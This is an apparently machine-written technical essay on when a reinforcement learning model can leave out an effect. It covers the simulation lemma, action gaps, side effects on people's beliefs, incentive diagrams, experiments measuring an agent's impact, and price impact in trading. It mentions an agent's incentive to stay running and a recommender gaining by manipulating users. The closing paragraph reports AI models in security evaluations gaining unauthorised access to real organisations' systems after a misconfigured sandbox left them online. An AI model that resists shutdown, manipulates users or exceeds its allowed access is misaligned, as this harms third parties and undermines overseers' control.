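Calculating the regret exactly requires a model of the effect that the designer hopes to leave out. The simulation lemma gives a rougher answer and needs only an upper limit on the effect's size. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the lemma in 2002 in work on exploration, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) explains and improves it.

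Let ε be the largest total absolute error in the model's next-state probabilities, over all states and actions. For example, if the model gives two outcomes a probability of 0.5 each and the true figures are 0.5005 and 0.4995, the total error is 0.001. Suppose also that rewards lie between 0 and *R* and that the model gets them right. Then for any policy,

value error ≤ γε*R* / (2(1 − γ)²)

where the value error is the difference between the policy's value in the model and in the true environment. No state can be worth more than *R*/(1 − γ), which is what the highest reward adds up to if the agent collects it at every step forever. A total error of ε puts ε/2 of the probability on the wrong states. One step's error therefore costs at most ε/2 times *R*/(1 − γ), and a factor of γ comes in because the loss starts one step later. The same error can happen again at every later step, and dividing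 by 1 − γ once more adds up the whole series. If the model also gets rewards wrong by up to ε_*R*, the limit rises by ε_*R*/(1 − γ), as in the version of the lemma in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026).

With ε = 0.001 and *R* = 1, the value error is at most 0.045 at γ = 0.9, where no policy can be worth more than 10, and at most 4.95 at γ = 0.99, where the limit is 100. The agent's horizon is ten times longer in the second case, but the error bound is 110 times larger, because the model can be wrong at more steps and each mistake can affect more future reward.

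Lobel and Parr show that the regret is at most twice the value error, because the model's value estimates can be too high for the policy it recommends and too low for the optimal policy, each by as much as the value error. Omitting an effect with ε = 0.001 therefore lowers the agent's return by at most 0.09 at γ = 0.9 and 9.9 at γ = 0.99. The model can safely omit the effect if the designer can tolerate a loss that large. Otherwise, the lemma doesn't show whether omitting it is safe.

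At very long horizons the lemma stops being informative. At γ = 0.9999 and the same ε, it allows a value error of about 50,000, although no policy can be worth more than 10,000. Lobel and Parr trace this to the step that adds up the series, which lets the model misplace another ε/2 of the probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. They instead track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the overlap, which for rewards between 0 and 1 gives

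value error ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

This comes to 8,333 at γ = 0.9999, and to 4.72 instead of 4.95 at γ = 0.99. They also prove that no smaller limit holds in general. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites this result to argue that better simulators require a better training objective, since a sharper analysis of the lemma would add little.

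### A hazard of one in a thousand

Suppose an agent has two actions. Action A pays 1, but each use has a 0.001 chance of ending all future reward. Action B pays 0.95 and is safe. For the heater controller, A could be a high-power setting that keeps the room a little closer to 20 °C but may burn out the heater for good. A model that omits this hazard *h* will always recommend A, because 1 is more than 0.95. The true values of always using one action are

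*V*(A) = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − *h*)) and *V*(B) = 0.95 / (1 − γ)

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| A in the model without the hazard | 10 | 100 |
| A in the true environment | 9.91 | 91.0 |
| B | 9.5 | 95 |
| Regret from ignoring the hazard | 0 | 4.0 |
| Largest regret the simulation lemma allows | 0.18 | 19.8 |

The hazard is the same in both columns, but it changes the decision only for the agent with the longer horizon. The last row uses ε = 0.002 because the model's probability of continuing is 0.001 too high and its probability of stopping is 0.001 too low.

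A calculation for a single use shows where the decision changes. Using A instead of B gains 0.05 now and puts the rest of the agent's future at risk. At γ = 0.99, carrying on with B from the next step is worth 0.99 × 95 = 94.05 today, so the risk costs 94.05*h*. The two are equal when

*h* = 0.05 / 94.05 ≈ 0.00053

or about one in 1,900. At γ = 0.9 the future is worth only 8.55, and the break-even hazard is about one in 170. For a hazard of exactly one in a thousand, the decision changes at γ ≈ 0.981, which corresponds to a horizon of about 54 steps.

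If the agent picks A or B by a coin toss, its choice carries only about 0.0005 bits of information about whether it will still be running at the next step. An agent that controls the lights in an empty building has one bit of influence over whether they are on, 2,000 times as much. But if its reward doesn't depend on the lights or the electricity they use, leaving them out of the model doesn't reduce the reward it can earn. A designer who kept only the effects above a threshold in bits would therefore model the lights and omit the hazard.

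### Why the limit is often far too cautious

In the hazard example, the lemma bounds the regret at 19.8, but the actual regret is 4.0. Suppose the designer tolerates a loss of 1% of the best value, or 0.95 at γ = 0.99. The lemma guarantees that the regret stays within this tolerance if the model omits a hazard of up to 0.000048. The regret actually stays within it up to a hazard of 0.00064, about 13 times as large.

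The lemma limits errors in values, but a choice between actions depends only on which value is higher. The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. Farahmand points out that, with two actions, the agent picks the better one whenever the error in each estimate is less than half the gap. If it picks the worse one, the gap was at most twice the larger error, so that single mistake loses no more value than that. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) gives the same rule for any finite number of actions. Its agents score actions with a predictive model and a learned estimate of each state's value, so an effect missing from the model leads directly to errors in the scores.

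In the hazard example at γ = 0.99, the model's estimate for always using A is 5 higher than its estimate for always using B. The estimate for A is 9.0 too high and the estimate for B is correct, so B is actually better and choosing A gives a regret of 4.0. At γ = 0.9, the estimate for A is higher by 0.5 and the error is only 0.09, which is too small to change the order.

A small gap limits the loss from one mistake, but the agent may repeat it. With the hazard included, using A once and then B forever is worth 94.96, only 0.04 less than using B throughout. The agent whose model omits the hazard chooses A at every step, and the losses add up to 4.0. Farahmand's proof adds up losses in this way over all the states the agent goes on to visit.

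The total reward lost to an error also depends on how often the agent meets a close choice. Farahmand assumes that the share of states with a gap between 0 and *t* is at most *c* × *t*^ζ, for some constants *c* and ζ. The regret is then at most a constant times the value error to the power 1 + ζ. If ζ = 1, halving the error halves both the share of states where it can change the choice and the most reward each wrong choice can lose, so the limit on the regret falls to a quarter. In his example, an algorithm improves its estimates round by round on a chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95. After *k* rounds, the value error has shrunk in proportion to γ^*k* and the regret roughly in proportion to γ^(1.85*k*). Over 50 rounds, the error would fall by a factor of about 13 and the regret by about 115.

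These results are less reassuring when a model omits an effect than when its estimates are still improving. An error from an omitted effect doesn't shrink as the algorithm runs, and Kolomeytsev constructs a case in which a lasting error in the scores keeps the regret above zero. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) reports large improvements from learning rules that widen the gap between an agent's estimates without changing the optimal policy. A wider gap protects a choice against imprecise estimates, but it wouldn't help an agent whose model omits the hazard, because widening the gap in favour of A would make the wrong choice harder to reverse.

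### Who is deciding

A model can be badly wrong about values without changing the agent's choice. Suppose the hazard comes from faulty wiring, which may destroy the heater at any step whichever action the controller takes. At γ = 0.99, A is then worth 91.0 and B is worth 86.4. A model that omits the fault overestimates A's value by 9.0, but A is still the better action, so the controller has no regret. The error can still affect the owner's decision about whether to install the system. If installation costs 93, the model predicts a gain of 7, but the true result is a loss of 2. Likewise, the two seconds that the hospital's parked robot adds to a nurse's walk matter when the hospital decides whether to buy the robot, but not when the robot chooses an action.

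An effect that all actions share can change the agent's choice unless it changes the value of every option by the same amount. The faulty wiring changes these values by different amounts. As Lobel and Parr observe, a constant chance of ending acts like a lower discount factor, here 0.989 instead of 0.99. A reward of 1 that is 100 steps away is then worth 0.33 now instead of 0.37. An agent offered 0.35 now instead should wait for the later reward if the wiring is sound, and take the 0.35 if it isn't.

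Other people may care about effects that the agent's reward leaves out. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) use the title's term for effects on knowledge or beliefs that the agent's objective doesn't explicitly specify. If someone secretly eats the cake in the fridge, the rest of the household still believes there is cake, and that belief is now false. A robot that clears a table by throwing things over its shoulder may itself lose track of where they are. Even a true belief can do harm, as when a virtual assistant correctly says that the shopping centre is open and its user goes there and catches a disease.

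Standard reward functions depend on the state of the environment, not on anyone's beliefs about it. Klassen and colleagues tested the consequences of this in a simulated kitchen, where a robot cooks a meal and leaves before a person comes in. The person can't see what the robot does or what is in a closed cupboard. The robot and the person each lose 1 point for every action they take. The table compares a robot that considers only its own reward with one that also considers what the person will believe.

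| What the self-interested robot does | Cost to the person | Cost to the robot of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the dishes in a different cupboard, so the person has to search | 7 | 4 |
| The same, with a person who looks in only one cupboard | Can't finish the task | 4 |
| Knocks over a "wet floor" sign, and the person slips | 10 | 2 |
| Leaves a cupboard open, and the person eats expired food from it | 8 | 1 |

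The robot's regret, measured by its own reward, is zero in every row because the shortcut is its best policy. The effect on the person's beliefs matters to the decision only when the person's losses are counted.

To make them count, Klassen and colleagues gave the robot an extra reward when it finished, proportional to how well the person could expect to do afterwards. This reward depends on what the person has observed as well as on the state of the kitchen, because the same kitchen is worth less to someone who will look in the wrong cupboard. Another version of the robot, which took the person's reward into account but was designed as if the person could see everything, still knocked over the sign and left the cupboard open.

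The result also depends on how much weight the person's reward gets. In the first row, the robot considered it equally likely that the person would want the dishes, which it had moved, or the cooking utensils, which it had left in the right place. The shortcut therefore lowered the person's reward by 3.5 on average and raised the robot's by 4. With equal weights, the shortcut would have been better than putting everything back, but Klassen and colleagues gave the person's reward about four times the weight of the robot's. They also wrote the person's possible policies by hand. Their method discourages false beliefs only to the extent that they lower the person's reward, so someone who thinks misleading people is bad in itself would need a different reward for the robot.

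Conversational agents can affect people's beliefs far more directly than a kitchen robot can. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that AI agents could manipulate people through persuasion and that people could stop checking what the agents produce. It argues that these effects are what matter for ethics and safety, whether or not the agents have justified beliefs of their own.

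### Whether the agent gains from the effect

The kitchen robot gets no extra reward when the person slips. An effect on people is more worrying if it increases the agent's reward, because a better optimiser will then cause more of it.

One way to look for such effects is through the value of control. A variable has positive value of control if the agent could get more reward by setting it directly:

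max over π of E[*U*] < max over π and *g* of E[*U*_*g*]

where *U* is the total reward and *g* is a rule that sets the variable in place of its usual causes. This includes far too much, as Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out. A chess program would always gain if its opponent resigned at once, but that has no bearing on its play if none of its moves can bring it about.

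Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, therefore define an instrumental control incentive, which also requires that the agent's decision be able to affect the variable. Imagine that the variable *X* takes the value it would have had under some other decision *d*, while everything else follows from the decision the agent actually made. There is an incentive if, for every optimal policy, some such change would alter the expected reward:

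E[*U*, with *X* as it would be under *d*] ≠ E[*U*]

In the hazard example at γ = 0.99, let *X* be whether the agent is still running at each later step. The optimal policy, using B, is worth 95. If the agent received B's rewards but faced A's risks, it would get only 86.4, so it has an instrumental control incentive to stay running.

A diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects is often enough to rule such incentives out. Everitt and colleagues prove that an incentive on *X* is possible if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the agent's decision through *X* to its reward. In their main example, a program recommends posts and gets a reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which in turn influence the clicks, so the program may gain by making the user more emotional and easier to predict. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks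 and have value of control, but there is no incentive on them because the posts can't change what the user thought before seeing them.

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the program for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The reward then no longer depends on the user's later opinions, so the program gains nothing by changing them. The posts may still change those opinions as a side effect, but the definition of an instrumental control incentive deliberately excludes side effects.

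*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) illustrates the distinction between intended outcomes and side effects with Bob, who sets fire to his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car. Under the paper's first definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed to follow from it too. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. A guarantee that the car would be destroyed anyway wouldn't change his mind, so its destruction is a side effect. Bob could therefore use a model that left out Alice's car without making a worse decision by his own goals, but Alice has good reason to want the car included.

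Ward and colleagues also describe a recommender that can earn the same reward from addictive videos as from ones that suit the viewer. Its action gap is zero, so the slightest error in its model could decide which kind it shows. The viewer may lose a lot if it shows the addictive ones.

When only the agent's own reward matters, the diagram can rule out some effects. If no chain leads from the decision through a variable to the reward, a model can omit the agent's effect on that variable without regret. If there is a chain, the designer still has to calculate whether the effect is large enough to change the decision. With a hazard of 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the agent still has an incentive to stay running, but A is worth 99.0 at γ = 0.99 and remains better than B, so a model can omit the hazard without regret. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't compare the strength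 of incentives, and that the designer must know which variables affect which.

### What the regret can miss

Whether an effect is large enough to change a decision depends on the goal as well as the physics. If B's reward were 0.90 instead of 0.95, A would also be the better action at γ = 0.99, and the designer could leave the hazard out of the model. That model may not be good enough for a different goal, so anyone who calls an effect negligible should also state the reward, the discount factor and the tolerance. If the goal is likely to change, the designer can calculate the regret for each likely goal and use the largest.

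Judging an omission by comparing the model with the true environment may also seem circular, because a designer who already had a model of the true environment would have no need for the other one. Break-even figures avoid part of this problem. A designer who doesn't know the hazard of A can still work out that it matters above one in 1,900, and then judge whether a hazard that large is plausible. But this works only for effects that somebody has thought of. Nobody calculates a break-even level of carbon monoxide for a controller that has only ever run an electric heater. The simulation lemma doesn't help either, because its ε has to cover effects nobody has imagined.

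Omitting several effects can also cause regret even when omitting any one of them would not. Suppose A has ten independent faults, each with a 0.0001 chance per use of ending all future reward. Leaving out one fault causes no regret, whether the model includes the other nine or A has no other faults. But if the designer tests each fault separately and drops all ten as harmless, the total hazard is 0.001 and the regret is 4.0. The designer should therefore test the omitted effects as a group. The simulation lemma allows for this, because the total error in the probabilities is at most the sum of the separate errors.

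The most serious problem is irreversible harm. At γ = 0.9, ignoring the hazard causes no regret, so by this criterion the model can leave it out. Yet an agent that uses A at every step has a 63% chance of ending all future reward within 1,000 steps. This risk barely affects the calculation because, at γ = 0.9, rewards that far away count for almost nothing. The calculation also counts the end only as an absence of reward, so the value from then on is zero whether the heater burns out or the house burns down.

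The designer can add a penalty for the ending itself. At γ = 0.9, B becomes the better action once the penalty exceeds about 41 times A's reward per step, and most people would consider the loss of a house much worse than that. This only helps if the designer has foreseen the harm and can quantify it. The designer could also use the discount factor of the people who would suffer the harm, which may be much closer to 1 than the one that suits the learning algorithm.

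The designer can also limit the probability of irreversible harm separately, so that no amount of reward can compensate for exceeding the limit. If the chance of losing the heater within 1,000 steps must stay below 1%, the hazard per use can be at most about one in 100,000. The hazard of A is 100 times that, so the designer would have to include it in the model at any discount factor.

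## Testing for an effect in a running system

Whether an effect matters to a decision depends on measurements such as how far the thermometer reads high or how often the heater burns out. An experiment to take these measurements should start with a list of every variable that affects the agent's reward, and any others that the people around the agent would want to know about, such as carbon monoxide. If a variable's spread matters as well as its mean, the list should include both.

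Each variable then needs a tolerance, which the designer can take from the regret calculation. A laboratory that can accept 0.1 °C uses that as its tolerance, and an owner worried about burn-out uses the break-even hazard. The designer should write down the variables and their tolerances before looking at any data, because it is easy to choose a tolerance that fits the results once they are known.

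### Which arms to compare

The experimenter runs the system many times and randomly assigns each run to an arm: agent absent, agent idle, agent acting at random, or agent following its policy. The same instrument, independent of the agent, records the variables in every arm. The agent's own thermometer, for example, would be unsuitable because it is missing from one arm and may be warmed by its own current in the others. The agent can affect the environment by measuring it or just by being physically present, so the idle arm needs two versions, one with the agent's sensors off and one with them on.

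| Comparison | Route it isolates |
|---|---|
| Absent, against idle with sensors off | Physical presence |
| Idle with sensors off, against idle with sensors on | Measurement |
| Idle with sensors on, against acting at random | Actions |
| Acting at random, against following the policy, for the same action in the same state | Others' responses to the policy |

The third comparison can miss an effect that cancels out. If an agent pushes a cart left or right at random, each push moves the cart, but its average position stays the same. Comparing runs that began with a left push to runs that began with a right push reveals the effect.

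The last comparison holds the state and action fixed because the two arms also differ in how often the agent takes each action. If the electricity supplier reads the heater controller's program, for example, the six o'clock price will be higher in the policy arm than in the random arm, even on mornings when both leave the heater off. A variable missing from the state, such as the house's power use the day before, could produce the same difference if the price depended on it. A cleaner test uses two controllers that send identical commands and lets the supplier read only one controller's program.

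The total effect of all the routes together is the difference between the policy arm and the absent arm.

### Showing that an effect is small

A non-significant difference between two arms is weak evidence that the agent has no effect, although many people would draw that conclusion. A significance test assumes that there is no effect and measures how strongly the data contradict this assumption, so a small or careless experiment will usually give a non-significant result. With 20 runs per arm, a difference has to exceed about 0.6 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. If the agent shifts the mean by 0.3 standard deviations, the result will be non-significant about five times in six. With a million runs per arm, even a shift of 0.005 standard deviations will usually be significant, though it may be far too small to matter.

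An equivalence test assumes that the effect is at least as large as the tolerance unless the data rule this out. The experimenter computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the arms and calls the effect negligible only if the whole interval lies between minus the tolerance and plus the tolerance. An effect as large as the tolerance then has at most a 5% chance of being called negligible. If the interval lies entirely outside this range, the effect is too large to ignore, and if it lies partly inside, the experiment needs more runs.

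Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 standard deviations and the experimenter wants a 90% chance of passing when the true shift is zero. The number of runs per arm is

*n* = 2 × (1.645 + 1.645)² / 0.1² ≈ 2,165

The first 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of a false pass. The second comes from the 10% risk of a false alarm, which the test splits evenly between upward and downward shifts. With this many runs, the confidence interval extends 0.05 standard deviations on each side of the measured difference, so an agent passes only if its measured difference is below 0.05. An agent with a true shift of 0.05 is within the tolerance but passes only half the time. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of runs required.

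If the laboratory's mean daily temperature has a standard deviation of 1 °C across days, a tolerance of 0.1 °C is 0.1 standard deviations, and 2,165 one-day runs take nearly six years per arm. Most of that variation comes from the weather, and the experimenter can remove the weather's effect by comparing two similar rooms on the same day, tossing a coin to decide which one gets the agent. If the two rooms' temperatures have a correlation of 0.9, 217 days are enough.

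Testing several variables takes more runs, because the agent has to pass on all of them. With five independent variables and a 90% chance of passing on each, a harmless agent passes on all five only 59% of the time. Raising that overall chance to 90% takes about 3,130 runs per arm.

### Ruling out a rare event

In the earlier hazard example, the high-power setting was a mistake for the far-sighted controller if it burned out the heater more than about once in 1,900 uses, a hazard of 0.00053 per use. If the hazard were exactly that large, the chance of *n* uses without a burn-out would be

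(1 − 0.00053)^*n*

which falls to 5% after about 5,600 uses. A run of 5,600 uses without a burn-out therefore rules out a hazard of that size with 95% confidence. For any small hazard, the number of uses needed is about 3 divided by the hazard. A test that allows for one burn-out needs about 8,900 uses.

Even a heater with a true hazard of 0.0001, well below the break-even point, has a 43% chance of burning out at least once in 5,600 uses. The controller acts once a minute, so 5,600 uses take about four days. The stricter limit of one in 100,000 for irreversible harm would require 300,000 uses, or about seven months without a break.

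The calculation assumes that every use carries the same independent risk. The test would miss the effects of wear if it used 5,600 new heaters once each, and it would miss differences between heaters if it used one heater 5,600 times. The test can also cause the harm it is meant to rule out, which is acceptable if the worst outcome is a broken heater but not if a house could burn down.

### Carry-over, spillover and slow adaptation

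The sample sizes above assume that runs don't affect one another, which may be false for two flats in the same building. If the agent's heater warms its own flat by one degree and the flat next door by 0.2, a comparison between them shows an effect of only 0.8. A supplier who responds to the controller by raising the price for every customer causes a worse error, because customers in both arms pay more and the comparison shows no effect. The experimenter can reduce such spillover by assigning whole buildings or towns to each arm, but this leaves fewer independent runs. If the flats in each building vary together, a thousand flats in 20 buildings may give little more information than 20 independent runs.

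Often the experimenter has only one copy of the system. A city has one road network, for example, so the experimenter can't run it with and without the agent on the same day. A partial remedy is to alternate periods when the agent is active with periods when it is idle or absent. The system then serves as its own control, and if all the flats in a building switch together, spillover between them no longer matters.

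Alternating brings a problem of its own, because effects carry over from one period into the next. Suppose that the agent's effect on a room builds up and fades with a time constant *τ* of three hours, as the walls warm and cool. If the agent is on and off for alternate periods of length *L*, a comparison of the average temperatures shows only a fraction of the full effect:

1 − (2*τ*/*L*) × tanh(*L*/2*τ*)

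With three-hour periods, the experimenter would measure only 8% of the effect. With one-day periods, the figure is 75%. Discarding the first nine hours of each day raises it to 98% but loses more than a third of the data. The experimenter should also randomize the order of the periods. Otherwise, if the agent happens to run on weekdays and is off at weekends, the measured effect will include every other difference between weekdays and weekends.

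Alternating between two policies doesn't help when others adapt slowly, because they will respond to the average of the two, like the drivers who met a car that chose careful or aggressive driving at random each day. The experimenter would have to make each period longer than others take to adapt, and might then get only one or two periods a year.

Choosing different arms or periods will not reveal an effect on a variable that nobody records, such as the carbon monoxide level in a room heated by a gas burner without a flue. The experimenter may notice such an effect by also recording variables that are not in the model, or by asking the people in the room.

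### Trading against a replayed market

Trading has most of these problems. There is one market for a stock, other traders react to what the agent does, and their reactions can outlast the trade. An exchange's order book lists offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A market order trades immediately against the best offers in the book. The price is usually measured as the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell.

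Designers usually test a trading program by replaying historical data. In the simplest version, the program trades at the recorded prices, which assumes that its orders don't affect the market. A more careful version replays every recorded order, so the program's orders use up offers in the order book, but the other traders still do exactly what they did originally. *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (Jerome, Palmer and Savani, 2022) uses this version and notes that it is perfect for a program that places no orders. For a program that places small orders, the paper has to assume that these don't change later orders much, and it warns that the assumption fails if the program accounts for too large a share of the orders.

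In *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019) compared replay with an interactive simulation, where artificial traders respond to the market. They replayed an hour of real orders and added a market order twice the size of the best offer, in 100 runs for buying and 100 for selling. The price jumped and then moved back towards its original course, faster after sales than after purchases. They also tried orders of 50%, 200%, 300% and 1,000% of the best offer. Larger orders moved the price further and for longer, while the smallest moved the average price slightly in the opposite direction.

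The interactive market had 100 simple traders who bought or sold at random, at prices that depended on their estimate of the stock's value. The agent placed one order large enough to take every offer within 1% of the best price. Balch and colleagues ran each simulation twice with the same random numbers. In one run the agent placed its order, and in the other it was present but idle, so any difference in price came from the order. They did this 100 times, and on average the price settled at a new level. One reason they give is that the order changed how many shares the other traders held, and therefore what they would pay for more.

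The two methods give different answers on whether an order has a lasting effect. The comparison doesn't show which is right, because the orders were of different sizes and the simulated traders were much simpler than real ones. Balch and colleagues say that no experiment in a real market could settle the question, because nobody can know how the market would have developed without the order. They also note that lasting impact is closer to what existing models predict.

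Recent work on execution, the task of buying or selling a large amount at low cost, has often used interactive simulation. In *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, Cheridito and Weiss (2025) separate direct impact, which comes from using up offers in the order book, from indirect impact, which comes from other traders adjusting to the agent. Historical data can show only direct impact. Before training their agent, they placed single orders of 10, 20 and 60 lots in simulated markets where about 100 lots changed hands over the whole period, and averaged the results of 10,000 simulations. An offer to sell 60 lots at the best selling price uses up no existing offers, but it lowered the price much more when some traders reacted to an imbalance between buying and selling offers than when all traders acted at random.

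Hafsi and Vittori (2024), in *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning in a Multi-Agent Market Simulator*, trained an agent to buy 20,000 shares within 30 minutes in the same simulator that Balch and colleagues used. They ran each strategy 50 times and used significance tests to compare the agent's costs with those of simpler strategies. This is the right kind of test for a claim that one strategy is better. But in a market with few trend-following traders, their agent significantly outperformed only a strategy that traded at random. It may still have been better or worse than the remaining strategies, because with 50 runs each, a difference of up to a third of a standard deviation would not have been significant.

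*Get Real* (Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, 2019) compared simulated markets with real ones on many statistics, such as how often large price changes occur, and found significant discrepancies. A designer therefore has to choose between recorded data from a real market, which doesn't respond to the agent's orders, and a simulation that responds but may not be realistic. The lack of response doesn't matter if an order is small enough, so the designer needs to know how far an order of a given size moves the price.

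### How far an order moves the price

Large investors split an order into many small ones and carry them out over minutes or hours. On average, the price moves against them by

*I* = *c* × σ × √(*Q*/*V*)

where *Q* is the total size of the order, *V* is the volume that everyone trades in a day, σ is the daily volatility and *c* is a constant. This is the square-root law. Four times the order moves the price only twice as far, but a very small order moves it further than one might expect from its size.

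The best evidence comes from Sato and Kanazawa (2024), *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, which used records of every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They counted each unbroken run of purchases or sales by one trader on one day as a single large order, and fitted the exponent separately for 2,299 single-stock datasets. The mean was 0.489. Artificial data with an exponent of exactly 0.5 also gave 0.489, so they attribute the shortfall from 0.5 to the method and put the corrected mean at 0.500. The constant *c* averaged 0.842. In the United States, *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) found an exponent of 0.50 for Apple shares, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.66.

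Suppose an agent expects a stock to rise by 0.1%, and the stock's daily volatility is 2%. With the Tokyo constant, buying 1% of the daily volume moves the price by

0.842 × 2% × √0.01 ≈ 0.17%

and buying 0.01% of the volume moves it by about 0.017%. The agent doesn't pay the full amount on every share, because the first ones are cheaper. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) notes that the price also follows a square root while the order is under way, so at a steady pace of buying the average cost is two thirds of the final move. The table works this out for a stock with a daily volume of $100 million, leaving aside fees and the cost of selling later.

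| Size of order | Final move in price | Average cost | Expected gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 (0.01% of volume) | 0.017% | $1 | $10 | +$9 |
| $350,000 (0.35%) | 0.100% | $232 | $350 | +$118 |
| $1,000,000 (1%) | 0.168% | $1,123 | $1,000 | −$123 |

In a replay at recorded prices, profit grows with order size, so the largest order looks best, with a profit of $1,000. In the market, that order loses money, as does any order above 0.79% of the volume. The most profitable size is about 0.35%. An agent that can buy only $10,000 at a time should buy whether or not its model includes impact, so its designer can leave impact out. Such an agent has very little performative power, as discussed earlier, over the price.

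These figures depend on how one measures volatility. Sato and Kanazawa use the difference between the day's highest and lowest price. If the 2% were instead the standard deviation of daily price changes, the range would be about 3.2% for a price that moves like a random walk. Every cost in the table would then be 1.6 times as large, but the smallest order would still make a profit.

The law is also less certain for very small orders. *Crossover from linear to square-root Market impact* (2018) analysed about eight million orders and found that the law holds for orders between roughly 0.1% and 10% of daily volume. Below that, impact was approximately proportional to size, which would reduce the smallest order's effect on the price from 0.017% to about 0.005%. But *Co-impact* (2018), using data from the same source, found that the measured impact stops shrinking below about 0.01% of volume.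 It attributes this to investors' tendency to trade in the same direction at the same time, so that a tiny order appears to move the price when most of the movement comes from other people's orders.

Random assignment prevents this kind of error, but none of these traders decided at random whether to buy. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, tried to separate the effect of buying from the reasons for buying. They scrambled the traders' identities in the Tokyo data and assembled artificial large orders from unrelated small ones. They found that the artificial orders followed the same square-root law, and concluded that impact is essentially mechanical and doesn't depend on what the trader knows. The result is hard to reconcile with theories in which the price moves because the order reveals information. But it still relies on orders that real traders chose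 to send when they did.

A firm could run the experiment by tossing a coin each day to decide whether to send its order. A daily price range of 2% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.25%, so a shift of 0.1% is 0.08 standard deviations. To show that a day-long order moves the price by less than 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,400 days with the order and 3,400 without, or 27 years of trading in one stock. Using many stocks would shorten the trial. Measuring over minutes instead of a day would too, but it would miss any slower response.

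### Whether an agent without impact needs reinforcement learning

In *ABIDES-Gym*, Amrouni, Moulin and colleagues (2021) criticise a training environment that replays historical prices. They argue that reinforcement learning is unnecessary if the agent's trades don't affect future prices.

This overlooks the agent's own holdings, which Amrouni and colleagues include in the state of both environments they built. In one, the agent can buy or sell 100 shares a minute. If it expects the price to jump at noon and wants to own 300 shares by then, it has to start buying at least three minutes earlier, even if its orders never move the price. In the other, it has four hours to buy 20,000 shares in orders of 50, with a decision every ten seconds and a penalty for every share it fails to buy. It needs at least 400 of its 1,440 decisions to buy all the shares, so it can wait for a better price at most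 1,040 times without falling short. In both environments, the agent's actions change its holdings even though the price is exogenous.

Trading fees have the same effect. Suppose a stock rises by 0.1% an hour for five hours, and buying and selling each cost 0.15%. An agent that looks only one hour ahead never buys, because it would pay 0.15% to gain 0.1%. An agent that plans for all five hours buys at the start, sells at the end and makes 0.2% after fees.

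The claim is right in a narrower case. If the agent pays no fees, can move to any position immediately, has no deadline and cares only about expected profit, then today's trade doesn't affect tomorrow's choices, and the agent can maximise each reward separately. Otherwise, it still has to plan, even without price impact. Without price impact, however, the agent doesn't need to explore the market, because the recorded prices would have been the same whatever it did. The designer can work out from one day's record what any sequence of trades would have earned that day.

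### A boundary in the wrong place

An experimenter can also be wrong about where the environment ends. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a statement published on 30 July by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes tests in which the models were told in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration left them connected to the internet, and in three incidents a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic found the incidents, which involved six runs, by reviewing 141,006 past runs. A random sample of 5,600 would have had a 78% chance of containing none of the six. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.
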